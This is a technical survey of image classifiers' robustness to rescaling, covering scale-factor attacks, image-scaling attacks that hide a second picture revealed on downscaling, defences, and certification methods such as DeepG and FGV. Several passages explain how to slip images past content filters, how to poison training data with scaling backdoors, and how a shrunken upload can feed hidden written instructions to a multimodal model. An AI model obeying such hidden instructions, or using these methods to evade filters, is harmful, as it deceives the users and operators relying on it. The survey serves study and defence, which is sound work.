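The main reason not to rely on augmentation alone is that it only samples scale factors. With PyTorch's default crops, about 7 per cent of the enlargements bring an object within 2 per cent of its size in the usual test, a range written as Sc(2) in certification papers. In 300 passes through the training set, each photograph therefore appears about 20 times within that range, each time with a different crop position and different proportions. The network's weights also change between those appearances, so a photograph classified correctly early in training may be misclassified by the end.

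Even if a network classifies every sampled rescaling of the training images correctly, it remains unchecked at the factors between the samples and on other images. A consistency penalty has the same limits, because the average disagreement between predictions on sampled copies can be small even when the disagreement at one factor is large. Training on the worst transformation a search finds focuses on likely failures, but a finite search can miss worse ones. Some researchers instead include the bounds used in a robustness proof in the training loss, to obtain networks whose robustness a verifier can prove.

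## How can an attacker exploit rescaling?

An attacker can look for a size at which a classifier makes a mistake, design pixel noise that keeps its effect after resizing, or prepare an image that turns into a different one when the system shrinks it. These attacks need different defences because the first exploits the network's sensitivity to content scaling, while the last exploits the resizing software and would work even against a perfect classifier.

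### Choosing a harmful size

An attacker can try to get a forbidden picture past a content filter by submitting it at several sizes and keeping whichever version the filter mislabels. The attacker needs only the filter's answers, not its weights. The scale factor is the only number to vary, so testing 100 factors takes 100 classifications. But the best-known studies of similar attacks either combined scaling with other transformations or left it out.

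*Geometric robustness of deep networks* (Kanbak, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2017) presents ManiFool, an algorithm that looks for the smallest geometric change that alters a classifier's label. At each step, it finds the small transformation that most reduces the current label's lead over a rival, applies it and checks the label again. Every intermediate image is a transformed copy of the original, with no added noise. The size of the change is the distance the image travels through the space of pixel values during the transformation, divided by the image's Euclidean norm (the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values). A network with a lower average distance is easier to fool.

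For a small network and 1,000 MNIST digits, the average distance was 1.68 when ManiFool could only shift the digits. It fell to 1.41 with shifts and scaling, 1.40 with shifts and rotation, and 1.26 with all three. Adding scaling to shifts reduced the distance by about 16 per cent, and adding rotation had nearly the same effect. The experiment did not include scaling by itself. Kanbak and colleagues also attacked ImageNet classifiers with combinations of shift, rotation and scaling, and with wider sets that add shear and perspective. Deeper networks were harder to fool than shallower ones of the same family, but ResNet-18 was easier to fool than VGG-16, which has fewer layers.

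*Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) tested shifts of up to about 10 per cent of the image's width and height and rotations of up to 30 degrees, but not rescaling. Its strongest attack tries every combination of five horizontal shifts, five vertical shifts and 31 angles, 775 in all.

They compared ordinary training with two defences. One is augmentation with random shifts and rotations. The other makes ten randomly transformed copies of each training picture, runs the network on all ten, and trains on the copy with the highest loss, which makes training about six times slower. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

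| Images and training | Unmodified | Random transformation | Worst of 775 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 92.6 | 60.9 | 2.8 |
| CIFAR-10, random augmentation | 90.0 | 90.9 | 58.9 |
| CIFAR-10, worst of ten | 91.3 | 92.4 | 69.2 |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 76.0 | 63.4 | 31.4 |
| ImageNet, random augmentation | 66.0 | 68.6 | 32.9 |
| ImageNet, worst of ten | 76.1 | 73.2 | 52.8 |

On ImageNet, random augmentation improved accuracy under random transformations by 5 points but worst-case accuracy by only 1.5, and it lowered accuracy on unmodified pictures by 10 points. Training on the worst of ten random transformations improved worst-case accuracy by 21 points without such a drop.

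Ten draws are enough to find common failures but not rare ones. If a fifth of the allowed transformations fool the network, the chance that ten draws include at least one of them is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 0.89

If only 1 per cent of the transformations fool the network, the chance of finding one is about 10 per cent. The network therefore often trains on failures that cover a wide range of transformations, but only occasionally on those that cover a narrow range.

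Engstrom and colleagues also tried an attack that follows the gradient of the loss, like ManiFool, though in a different form. After 200 steps it reduced the ordinary ImageNet network's accuracy only to 63.1 per cent, whereas picking the worst of ten random transformations reduced it to 47.8 per cent. The loss has many low peaks as the angle and the shift vary, and an attack that only climbs stops at one of them. Engstrom and colleagues therefore question how close ManiFool comes to the smallest harmful change. On MNIST, ManiFool came close, with an average distance of 1.26 for all three transformations, compared with 1.25 for a slower grid search. But Engstrom and colleagues saw fewer low peaks on MNIST than on the other datasets, so this agreement may not extend to photographs.

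The same doubt affects the defence that Kanbak and colleagues tested. They trained a ResNet-18 for one more pass through CIFAR-10, using pictures that ManiFool had altered with affine transformations, which include scaling, until the label changed. The average distance needed to fool the network rose from 1.13 to 1.78, compared with 1.55 after training on random transformations of similar size. Accuracy on unmodified pictures fell by 0.6 points. Because ManiFool supplied both the training pictures and the test, part of the increase in distance could mean that the algorithm had become worse at finding failures. But the network also made fewer mistakes on randomly transformed pictures, so at least some of the improvement was real.

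Engstrom and colleagues also tested a defence that classifies several randomly shifted and rotated copies of the input and returns the most frequent label. With worst-of-ten training, this raised worst-case accuracy to 82 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 56 per cent on ImageNet. But for an ordinarily trained MNIST network, voting lowered worst-case accuracy from 26.0 to 18.8 per cent, possibly because the defence rotates each copy by up to 15 degrees, so a digit that the attacker has already turned by 30 degrees may end up at 45.

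None of these figures measures how much damage a harmful scale factor does by itself. Hu and Shi describe enlargement as a possible attack, but they did not search for the worst factor for each photograph. Even the search over 775 combinations leaves gaps, because its angles are 2 degrees apart and its shifts on ImageNet are 12 pixels apart. The next section discusses proofs that cover every factor in a range.

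### Noise that survives resizing

Adversarial noise is a small change to an image's pixels, calculated to make a network give the wrong label. Resistance to such noise does not protect a network against geometric changes. In Engstrom and colleagues' tests, an MNIST network trained to resist pixel noise was correct on 1.2 per cent of digits at the worst combination of shift and rotation, compared with 26.0 per cent for an ordinary network.

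Resizing can nevertheless weaken the noise itself. The noise's effect depends on how individual pixels line up with the network's filters, and resizing blends neighbouring pixels and changes that alignment. Random resizing is a defence based on this. The system resizes each incoming image to a randomly chosen size and, if necessary, pads it to the size the network expects. An attacker who prepares the noise in advance doesn't know what the random size will be.

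The line filter −1, 2, −1 shows the effect. Suppose an attacker adds this pattern to a row of pixels:

+1, −1, +1, −1, +1, −1, +1, −1

At a pixel where the noise is +1, the filter's output rises by 2 + 1 + 1 = 4. If the system first shrinks the row to half its width with bilinear interpolation, each new pixel averages one pixel with noise +1 and one with noise −1, so the noise cancels out.

Now take a coarser pattern of the same strength:

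+1, +1, −1, −1, +1, +1, −1, −1

At the original size, the coarse pattern raises the filter's output by at most 2. After halving, it becomes +1, −1, +1, −1 and raises the output by 4. If the system picks one of the two sizes at random, the fine pattern raises the output by (4 + 0)/2 = 2 on average, while the coarse pattern, which is effective at both sizes, raises it by (2 + 4)/2 = 3.

An attacker can therefore choose noise by its average effect over the sizes the system might use. If *x* is the image, δ the noise, *y* the correct label and Rₛ the operation that resizes by the factor *s*, the quantity to increase is

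the average over s of loss(Rₛ(x + δ), y)

The attacker needs to know the range of possible sizes but not which one the system will pick. Such attacks weakened random resizing as a defence, because a network that classifies images well at many sizes tends to use features that survive resizing, and the attacker can target those features with noise.

The randomness still helps somewhat. In the example, an attacker who knew the size could always achieve an effect of 4, while the coarse pattern averages 3. Noise that must work at several sizes may therefore have to be stronger. But testing the defence against an attacker who ignores the resizing makes it look much better than it is.

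### Images that change when the system shrinks them

Software normally shrinks a large picture to the size the classifier expects, such as 224 by 224 pixels. In *Seeing is Not Believing*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2019) showed that an attacker can alter a picture of a sheep so that it still looks like a sheep at full size but looks like a wolf after shrinking. The classifier then correctly labels the shrunken picture a wolf, although a person looking at the full-size picture sees a sheep. According to *Decamouflage* (2020), for the attack to succeed, the altered picture must look like the original to people, and the network must recognise its shrunken version as the hidden image.

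An attacker can exploit rescaling because some resizing routines read only a small part of the source image. When software reduces an image from 896 by 896 pixels to 224 by 224, each output pixel corresponds to a 4 by 4 block of source pixels. Nearest-neighbour resizing copies only one of the 16 pixels in each block, so 1/16 of the source pixels determine the entire output.

More generally, a resizing routine computes each output pixel as a weighted sum of source pixels with weights w₁, w₂ and so on. To change the output pixel by *d*, the source pixels must change by a Euclidean norm of at least

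d / √(w₁² + w₂² + …)

Nearest neighbour has a single weight of 1, so the minimum is *d*. Averaging all 16 pixels gives each a weight of 1/16, so the square root is √(16/256) = 1/4 and the minimum is 4*d*. With the usual alignment of pixel centres, ordinary bilinear interpolation at this factor uses only four pixels, each with a weight of 1/4, so the minimum is 2*d*. The blocks do not overlap, so the same ratios apply to a whole image.

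The visibility of the change depends on which pixels it alters as well as on its norm. With nearest neighbour, each altered pixel has unaltered pixels on all sides, so the hidden picture appears at most as a grid of faint dots. With averaging, the lowest-norm change alters all 16 pixels in the block by *d*, which makes the hidden picture plainly visible.

Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, express the weakness in terms of the shrinking factor β and the kernel width σ, the number of source pixels that the routine reads in each direction for one output pixel. For square images, the share of source pixels that affect the output is at most

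σ² / β²

At β = 4, this gives 1/16 of the pixels for a width of 1, 1/4 for a width of 2, and all of them for a width of 4. The attacker usually can't change σ but can increase β by submitting a larger picture. Quiring and colleagues describe the attack as deliberate aliasing. The hidden picture is fine detail in the source, spaced to match the positions the routine samples.

### Attacks on software and online services

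Xiao and colleagues found that the attack worked on the default resizing routines of three widely used frameworks, Caffe, TensorFlow and Torch. They also tested four commercial image-recognition services whose resizing settings they did not know. They inferred the settings by sending test images and observing the labels. These settings are easy to guess because most systems use one of a few standard sizes and routines.

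They then prepared 935 pictures from 17 categories, none showing sheep or similar animals, and hid the same sheep picture in each. The services of Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent labelled every picture as a sheep or goat. Microsoft Azure returned the tag "sheep" with a confidence above 0.9 for more than 60 per cent of them. Xiao and colleagues reported the problem to the companies before publication. Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent confirmed it and began work on a fix, and Microsoft acknowledged it.

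These results show that the attack fooled the services, but people might have noticed something odd in the pictures. The pictures measured 800 by 600 pixels, so the services shrank them by factors of only about 2.3 to 3.6. Quiring and colleagues later asked 36 people to name what they saw in prepared pictures, and counted an attack as successful only if a person named the visible object and not the hidden one. With the vulnerable scaling routines, people missed most of the hidden images only when the factor exceeded 5.

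The attack has other limits. Xiao and colleagues note that a black picture is hard to hide in a white one because the dark dots show. Cropping or blurring before resizing can also disturb the hidden image, but an attacker who knows these exact steps can often compensate.

A hidden image can also corrupt training data. Someone could publish pictures that look correctly labelled at full size but show something else after shrinking. *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks* (2020) examines this use, including backdoors, which are patterns that make a trained network give a label the attacker chose. A person checking the full-size training pictures would not see a pattern that appears only after shrinking. Xiao and colleagues had no evidence in 2019 that anyone had poisoned a public dataset this way.

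In 2025, researchers reported extending the attack to deployed multimodal systems, which accept pictures as well as text. If such a system shrinks an uploaded picture before its model processes it, the model may receive written instructions that the user who uploaded the picture never saw.

### Safer resizing

The simplest remedy is to use a scaling routine that reads every source pixel. Quiring and colleagues inspected the code of three image libraries and found that routines with the same name can differ greatly in how many pixels they read. The table gives the kernel width in pixels, where β is the shrinking factor.

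| Routine | OpenCV 4.1 | TensorFlow 1.14 | Pillow 6.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bilinear | 2 | 2 | 2β |
| Bicubic | 4 | 4 | 4β |
| Area averaging | β | β | β |

Pillow's bilinear kernel widens with the downscaling factor, so the kernels of neighbouring output pixels overlap and the attacker can't set one output pixel without affecting others. At the time, PyTorch used Pillow's bilinear routine by default, but Pillow called directly defaulted to nearest neighbour.

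Quiring and colleagues tested the attack on 600 ImageNet pictures, using shrinking factors from 2 to 10 and the VGG19 network. They counted an attack as successful if the network's five most likely labels for the shrunken picture included at least one of its five most likely labels for the intended hidden picture. The attack succeeded against all the bilinear and bicubic routines, with a success rate of 87 per cent for Pillow's bilinear version. But participants in the user study always spotted the hidden object in the pictures made for Pillow's bilinear and bicubic routines. These two routines therefore let the attacker control the output but make the manipulation visible, which protects a system only if somebody looks at the full-size picture.

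Area averaging resisted the standard attack. A network may still misclassify the shrunken picture, because the altered pixels contribute to the average and leave faint traces. Averaging can also blur detail the network needs, and reading every pixel takes longer. *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020) reports that antialiasing (blurring before sampling) reduces performance by only a couple of per cent and concludes that it removes the threat completely, at least in the form it studied.

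Quiring and colleagues' second defence filters the picture before it is resized. The resizing code determines which pixels it will read, so the filter can replace each of them with the median of the surrounding unread pixels. For nearest-neighbour resizing by a factor of 4, the filter uses an 8-by-8 window containing about 60 unread pixels. To force the median to a chosen value, an attacker has to alter roughly half of them, around 30 pixels instead of one. Quiring and colleagues report that even attackers who knew about the filter could not control the result without leaving strong visible marks.

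The filter restores the original content better than averaging does, so the network usually recognises the visible object again, but computing time grows with the square of the shrinking factor. A faster version replaces each pixel with a randomly chosen neighbour but produces a rougher picture. Xiao and colleagues had earlier suggested deleting random rows and columns before resizing, which makes the sampled positions unpredictable.

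### Detecting a hidden image

Detection methods check images for signs of manipulation without changing the resizing routine. One early method, described in *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks*, shrinks the picture, enlarges it again and compares the result with the original. An ordinary photograph loses detail but still shows the same scene, whereas a picture of a sheep that was manipulated to turn into a wolf when shrunk still shows the wolf after it is enlarged.

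Quiring and colleagues preferred prevention in 2020 because a system that only detects attacks must still decide what to do with the rejected pictures. But as Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023) point out in *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning*, detection can also protect proprietary systems whose components the operator cannot change. Their detectors reliably found attacks that replace the entire shrunken image, even when the attacker adapted to the detector. They also performed well when only a small part of the image was altered, which is harder to detect because most of the picture is unchanged.

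An attacker does not need to hide a recognisable object. *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* (2021) describes the network and the resizing routine as two targets within the same system, and adversarial noise can be aimed at both. If a noise pattern fools the network at 224 by 224 pixels, an attacker can produce it through nearest-neighbour resizing from 896 by 896 with a change of the same Euclidean norm, in an image with 16 times as many pixels. If resizing averages the pixels instead, the norm has to be four times as large.

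### Certifying the image before resizing

A proof about the 224-by-224 image says nothing directly about the larger picture that the user submitted. But resizing between two fixed sizes is linear, because each output pixel is a weighted sum of source pixels and the weights don't depend on the picture. If *x* lists the pixel values of the full-size image, the resized image is

W · x

where W is a fixed table of weights. A verifier can therefore treat resizing as the first layer of the network and state its guarantee for the original picture.

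*REaaS* (Qu, Jia and Gong, 2023) applies this method to a cloud service that converts customers' images into lists of numbers called features. Each customer's classifier then labels the features. If an image has the wrong size, the service resizes it with bilinear interpolation and adds W as a linear layer in front of its network. The customer receives a certified radius R, and the label is guaranteed to stay the same for any change to the submitted image with a Euclidean norm below R.

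The calculation has three steps. The customer obtains the features of the picture, then uses any standard certification method to find how far the features can move without changing the label. Call this distance R_F. The service then looks for a radius in pixel space that keeps the features within R_F. For a candidate radius, it computes a lower and an upper limit on the change in each feature, takes the larger of the two in absolute value, and combines these values as

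√(sum of the squared limits)

Suppose the first of two features can change by between −0.3 and 0.2, and the second by between −0.1 and 0.4. Together they can move a distance of at most √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5. If R_F is 0.6, the candidate radius is safe and the service tries a larger one; if R_F is 0.4, it tries a smaller one. The limits may overestimate the true change, so the final radius can be smaller than necessary but not too large.

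The choice of resizing routine also affects such a guarantee, and the effect can be calculated from the weights in W. Suppose a proof holds for all changes with a norm below R in the 224-by-224 image. When shrinking by 4, a change to the source reaches the network with at most its full norm under nearest neighbour, half under the bilinear rule described above, and a quarter under averaging. The guarantee for the source image is therefore at least R, 2R or 4R, respectively. Since the source has 16 times as many pixels, the 4R radius under averaging allows the same typical change per pixel as R does in the small image, while the radius under nearest neighbour allows only a quarter as much. Quiring and colleagues' median filter would be harder to include, because a median is not a weighted sum with fixed weights.

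Certified radii are far too small to rule out a hidden picture. In one of Qu and colleagues' tests, on photographs of house numbers, the average radius under probabilistic certificates was 0.275 with their training method and 0.014 or less with two others. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing each of the 50,176 pixels that nearest-neighbour resizing samples from a greyscale picture by 0.25 gives a change with a norm of 0.25 × 224 = 56. The certificates protect against faint noise, but protection against hidden images still requires a safer resizing routine.

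Rounding matters at this scale too. Many programs round each resized pixel to one of 256 brightness levels, which W does not include. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, rounding can move the network's input by a norm of up to

√3072 × 0.5/255 = 0.11

which is a large part of a radius of 0.275. A proof about the complete system has to allow for it.

The linear layer also covers only one resizing operation at a time. Content scaling by a fixed factor is linear too, but its table of weights changes with the factor, so a certificate for one table doesn't apply to a range of factors.

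## How can one bound every pixel over a whole range of scale factors?

Because a scale factor is a single number, testing a fine grid of factors takes only 41 tests per image for the range from 0.98 to 1.02 in steps of 0.001, but the grid can miss a failure between its points.

The grid becomes a proof if there is a known limit on how fast the scores can change. Let m(s) be the lead of the correct class at the scale factor *s*, meaning its score minus the highest other score. Suppose that

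|m(s) − m(t)| ≤ L · |s − t|

for any two factors *s* and *t* in the range. A number L with this property is a Lipschitz constant. If the tested factors are *h* apart, every factor in the range lies within h/2 of a tested one, so the lead is never below

smallest tested lead − L · h/2

With a smallest tested lead of 0.5 and a spacing of 0.001, this is positive only if L is less than 1,000.

Computing the smallest valid L for a neural network exactly is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every network. A proof can use a larger value, and the simplest way to get one is to multiply together the layers' maximum amplifications. For example, five layers that each amplify a change by at most 10 give an L of 100,000. The smallest valid L is usually far lower, because no single input causes the maximum amplification in every layer.

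Testing can prove robustness when there are only finitely many different images. With nearest-neighbour resizing, for example, every new pixel copies an old one, so the image changes only at certain scale factors. Bilinear interpolation changes the image continuously as the scale factor varies. Balunović, Baader and colleagues point out in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* that earlier research could rely on brute force because it considered a finite set of images, whereas a continuous range of factors produces uncountably many.

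### Searching without a known limit

GeoRobust, presented by Wang and colleagues in *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-scale Neural Networks*, searches for the worst scale factor without knowing L. For a range from 0.7 to 1.3, it first measures the lead at 0.8, 1 and 1.2, the centres of three equal intervals. It then divides the most promising intervals into three and repeats the process. An interval is promising if the lead at its centre is small, or if the interval is wide enough that the lead could be smaller elsewhere in it.

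Every interval is eventually divided, so the search approaches the true minimum as long as the scores change at a limited rate. For a single parameter, with the range rescaled to length 1, the error after T rounds is less than

L / (T + 1)

This guarantee doesn't tell the user when to stop, because the necessary number of rounds depends on the unknown L.

GeoRobust therefore estimates a lower limit from its samples. It takes the steepest slope K between neighbouring sampled points and computes

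smallest sampled lead − K · half the width of the interval around that sample

Suppose the leads at 0.8, 1 and 1.2 are 2.0, 2.2 and 2.1. The slopes between neighbouring samples are 1 and 0.5 in size, so K is the larger, 1. The interval around 0.8 has a half-width of 0.1, which gives an estimate of 2.0 − 0.1 = 1.9. This is positive, so GeoRobust would count the image as verified if it stopped there. Yet the lead could fall to −1 at a factor of 0.93, because it can change much faster between two samples than their average slope, and the calculation covers only one of the three intervals. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the search must first locate the interval containing the global minimum. Real runs use much shorter intervals, which makes a missed failure less likely but still possible.

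In tests with scale factors from 0.7 to 1.3, GeoRobust verified 99.2 per cent of MNIST digits and 63.4 per cent of CIFAR-10 photographs, taking 0.18 and 0.72 seconds per image. A grid search, which Wang and colleagues treat as the ground truth, gave the same percentages. GeoRobust therefore finds about as many failures as a grid does, but this comparison can't detect failures that both miss.

With more transformation parameters, the search and the estimate can give different results. For an ImageNet ResNet50 under combined rotation, shifts and scaling of up to 10 per cent, the search left 54.0 per cent of images correctly classified, but the estimated lower limit was positive for only 31.1 per cent.

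*Scalable Neural Network Geometric Robustness Validation via Hölder Optimisation* (Zhang, Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2025) describes a related tool, H²V, which also refines its estimate of the rate of change as it searches. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that H²V, "in common with current methods", might settle on a local minimum and wrongly report that a network is robust. They identify conditions under which this cannot happen, and found no incorrect results on a large set of benchmarks. Cohen and colleagues still class the method as unsound, meaning it can declare a non-robust case robust, and exclude it from their comparison.

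Both sides can accept the benchmark results, because their disagreement is about whether an estimated rate of change is good enough for a proof. Tools that estimate the rate need only a network's outputs, so they work on large networks that current proof methods can't handle. H²V, for example, has been run on ResNet152 and vision transformers. That is a considerable advantage for finding failures, but a deterministic certificate needs a proven rate of change.

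### The range of one pixel

Such a rate is much easier to prove for a pixel than for a network's output, because the scaling formula is short and known exactly. Most deterministic methods therefore work in two stages. They first bound each pixel's value over the whole range of scale factors, then use bound propagation to compute what each layer of the network can output. If the correct class is guaranteed to score highest for every image within the pixel bounds, the label is proved for the whole range.

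Take a pixel 10 positions to the right of the centre, with scale factors from 0.98 to 1.02, and consider only the horizontal direction. The source point lies at 10/s, which ranges from 9.80 to 10.20. Let the source pixels at positions 9, 10 and 11 have the values 0.2, 0.8 and 0.1. The value is then

at s = 0.98: 0.80 · 0.8 + 0.20 · 0.1 = 0.657

at s = 1: 0.800

at s = 1.02: 0.20 · 0.2 + 0.80 · 0.8 = 0.682

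using unrounded weights. The value rises steadily up to *s* = 1 and falls steadily after it, so the true range is 0.657 to 0.800.

Interval arithmetic is a simpler way to calculate limits. It replaces every quantity in a formula with its lowest and highest possible values and combines these at each step. Bilinear interpolation in one dimension gives the source pixel at position *k* the weight

max(0, 1 − |10/s − k|)

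and interval arithmetic produces these limits:

| Source pixel | Value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.2 | 0 to 0.196 | 0 to 0.0392 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 0.796 to 1 | 0.6367 to 0.8000 |
| 11 | 0.1 | 0 to 0.204 | 0 to 0.0204 |
| Sum | | | 0.637 to 0.860 |

These limits are sound but too wide. The upper limit exceeds every source pixel, which is impossible for a weighted average. Each row is correct by itself, but the three weights always add up to 1, so they can't all be at their highest for the same scale factor. Interval arithmetic doesn't account for this dependence between the weights.

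The problem gets worse further from the centre. A pixel near the edge of an image 224 pixels wide lies about 112 positions from the centre. Over the same range of factors, its source point ranges from 109.8 to 114.3, a shift of more than 2 pixels in each direction. Seven source pixels can contribute, and each of the five in the middle can have any weight between 0 and 1.

Suppose this part of the picture is plain grey, with every source pixel equal to 0.5. Rescaling changes nothing, so the true value is always 0.5. Interval arithmetic gives bounds of 0 and 2.74. Clipped to the valid brightness range, these become 0 and 1, which rule out no possible brightness.

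A source point moves a distance proportional to the pixel's distance from the centre, so a range of plus or minus 2 per cent is much harder to certify on a large image than on a small one.

### Dividing the range of factors

Parameter splitting tightens the pixel bounds by dividing the range of scale factors into short intervals and proving the label on each one separately. The intervals cover the whole range, so the label is proved for every factor if all the proofs succeed. If any proof fails, the range as a whole remains unproved, but the verifier can divide that interval again.

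In the example, the true range for factors from 0.98 to 0.99 is 0.657 to 0.729. Interval arithmetic gives 0.647 to 0.740, which is too wide by about 0.010 at each end. For the undivided range, the computed interval was too wide by 0.020 at the bottom and 0.060 at the top.

Splitting also preserves some of the connection between different pixels. Suppose that two pixels have the values

A = 0.5 + 5(s − 1) and B = 0.4 + 5(s − 1)

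and that the correct class wins whenever A is greater than B. The difference is always 0.1, so the class always wins. But over the range from 0.98 to 1.02, A lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and B between 0.3 and 0.5, so interval arithmetic puts A − B between −0.1 and 0.3 and the proof fails. If the range is divided into 40 intervals, each pixel changes by only 0.005 within an interval. The difference then lies between 0.095 and 0.105, and all 40 proofs succeed.

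A verifier can avoid much of this splitting by keeping the scale factor in its formulas. If it stores A and B as expressions in *s*, subtracting them cancels the *s* terms and leaves 0.1.

As Batten and colleagues describe it, Semantify-NN (2020) keeps the connection by adding the transformation to the front of the network as extra layers. The image is fixed and the scale factor is the input, so an existing verifier can analyse the transformation along with the classifier. But the verifier approximates each operation in the scaling formula separately, including the maximum and the absolute value, and the errors accumulate, so Semantify-NN relies heavily on splitting. Cohen and colleagues left it out of their tests because earlier research had found it less precise than DeepG and slower than FGV, two methods described below.

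### DeepG: fit, measure and shift

DeepG, the method of Balunović and colleagues, treats scaling and interpolation as one function and bounds the curve of each pixel's value against the scale factor between two straight lines. It first fits the lines to samples of the curve, then computes a proven limit on how far the curve can extend beyond them, and shifts them outwards by that amount.

**Fitting lines to samples.** Suppose DeepG samples the pixel from the previous example at four factors. (It normally picks samples at random, but evenly spaced ones make the arithmetic clearer.)

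| Scale factor | 0.985 | 0.995 | 1.005 | 1.015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel value | 0.693 | 0.765 | 0.770 | 0.711 |

It looks for the line that stays at or below all the samples with the smallest average distance from them. This is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software can solve exactly. A similar problem gives the upper line. With rounding, the results are

lower line: 0.702 + 0.60(s − 1)

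upper line: 0.768 + 0.53(s − 1)

Neither line is sound. At a factor of 0.98, the lower line gives 0.690, which is above the pixel's value of 0.657. At a factor of 1, the upper line gives 0.768, which is below the pixel's value of 0.800.

The source point lies at 10/*s*, so it moves by at most 10/0.98² = 10.4 pixels per unit of *s*. Neighbouring source pixels differ by at most 0.7, so the pixel's value changes by at most 10.4 × 0.7 = 7.3 per unit of *s*. After adding the slope of either line, the distance between the curve and that line changes by less than 8 per unit of *s*. This is the Lipschitz constant that a plain grid test lacks, and calculating it requires no knowledge of the network.

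**Shifting the lines.** Divide the range into 40 pieces, each 0.001 wide, and measure the distance between curve and line at the centre of each piece. At these centres, the curve falls below the lower line by at most 0.0295. No factor lies more than 0.0005 from a centre, so the curve can stray by at most another 8 × 0.0005 = 0.004 between them. Lowering the line by 0.034 is therefore enough. The same calculation for the upper line gives a shift of 0.033. The result is

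0.668 + 0.60(s − 1) ≤ pixel value ≤ 0.801 + 0.53(s − 1)

for every factor from 0.98 to 1.02.

DeepG divides the range of scale factors into pieces of unequal width. It repeatedly splits the piece where the violation could be largest, until the remaining uncertainty is below a chosen tolerance. Durand and colleagues apply the same kind of Lipschitz optimisation to camera motion.

The two lines are about 0.13 apart, compared with a gap of 0.22 for interval arithmetic. They can't follow the curve closely because it has a peak at *s* = 1. A well-placed split helps linear bounds much more than interval arithmetic. If the range is split at the peak, each half of the curve is almost straight, and two lines less than 0.001 apart can enclose it. Interval arithmetic still leaves a gap of 0.18 on the lower half and 0.20 on the upper half.

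Balunović and colleagues prove that the lines approach the best possible ones as the number of samples grows and the tolerance shrinks. In practice, moderate settings are enough. For rotations of up to 2 degrees combined with scaling of up to 5 per cent, 100 samples and a tolerance of 0.01 certified 96.5 per cent of images, and computing the lines took 1.2 seconds. With 10,000 samples and a tolerance of 0.00001, 98.2 per cent of images were certified, but computing the lines took 46.1 seconds. A tolerance of 0.1 was too coarse, certifying only 54.8 per cent.

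DeepG, which treats the whole transformation as one function, certified 75 per cent of images for scaling of up to 4 per cent either way. Separate linear approximations of each operation certified 23 per cent, and interval arithmetic certified none.

DeepG can handle wider ranges on simple pictures. On Fashion-MNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothing, it certified 70.8 per cent of the correctly classified images for scaling of up to 20 per cent. Interval arithmetic, with the same splits and about the same computing time, certified 19.1 per cent. Trying 100 random transformations produced a wrong label for 11.2 per cent. These percentages match 63, 17 and 10 out of 89 images, so 16 images had neither a proof from DeepG nor a known failure.

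### Several lines instead of two

Batten and colleagues fit the curve more closely by using several lines on each side. At every scale factor, the upper limit is the lowest of the upper lines, and the lower limit is the highest of the lower ones. For the pixel in the example, two upper lines can form a tent over the peak:

upper limit = the smaller of 0.8 + 7(s − 1) and 0.8 − 5.88(s − 1)

lower limit = 0.669 + 0.63(s − 1)

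The enclosed region is nearly a triangle, with about half the area of the strip between DeepG's two lines.

To find these lines, the method divides the range of factors into parts and fits one line to the samples in each part. Every line must also stay on the correct side of the samples in all the other parts. A Lipschitz calculation like DeepG's then determines how far to shift the lines.

With this approach, the verifier analyses the network only once, with all the lines together, whereas parameter splitting requires a separate analysis for every interval. Batten and colleagues think splitting takes too much computation for slow, precise verifiers such as their own, VENUS. VENUS represents the network exactly, as a mixed-integer linear program, which is an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers.

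The region between the lines must be convex, which limits how closely they can follow a curve. They can form a tent over a single peak but can't follow the dips between several peaks. Batten and colleagues measured how much area two lines on each side save compared with one. For scaling, the saving was greatest at a magnification of 1.25 and shrank at larger magnifications because the pixel curves become more complicated.

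They tested three networks on 50 MNIST digits each, without splitting and with a limit of 30 minutes per digit:

| Network | Largest factor | Lines per side | Proved robust (%) | Failure found (%) | Average time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 2 layers | 1.1 | 1 | 24 | 76 | 1.1 |
| Fully connected, 2 layers | 1.1 | 2 | 24 | 76 | 51 |
| Fully connected, 6 layers | 1.3 | 1 | 0 | 24 | 1,404 |
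| Fully connected, 6 layers | 1.3 | 2 | 0 | 78 | 727 |
| Convolutional | 1.3 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 1,750 |
| Convolutional | 1.3 | 2 | 10 | 4 | 1,663 |

On the smallest network, the extra lines added computing time without changing any result, because the pixel curves are almost straight over such a small range. On the six-layer network, they helped the verifier find real failures. On the convolutional network, they made the first proofs possible, but 86 per cent of the digits remained undecided after an average of almost 28 minutes.

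### Constant limits on a GPU

Yang and colleagues' Fast Geometric Verifier (FGV) uses simpler limits and splits the range of scale factors into many more intervals. It gives each pixel a constant lower and upper limit, calculated by interval arithmetic as in the one-pixel example. The limits for one interval are loose, but a GPU can process so many short intervals at once that this may not matter.

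Interpolation is awkward to run in parallel because each pixel needs different neighbours. FGV avoids this problem by applying the same weight formula to all pixels. The source positions and weights depend on the range of scale factors and the image's size, but not on its content, so FGV calculates them once and reuses them for a whole batch of images.

Yang and colleagues report that FGV is between 60 and 42,600 times faster than the best earlier verifier. This speed let them certify entire test sets of 10,000 images, whereas earlier studies had used 100 or 200. FGV is also fast enough to run during training, which makes certified geometric training possible.

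### Super-DeepG: formulas instead of a solver

DeepG's linear program and its repeated division of the range are both slow, and neither suits a GPU. Super-DeepG, which Cohen and colleagues published in April 2026, replaces both with formulas that a GPU can evaluate for all pixels at once.

The best lower line must touch at least one sample. If it lay strictly below all of them, raising it by half the smallest gap would bring it closer to every sample without crossing any. Super-DeepG therefore searches for the best line through each sample in turn.

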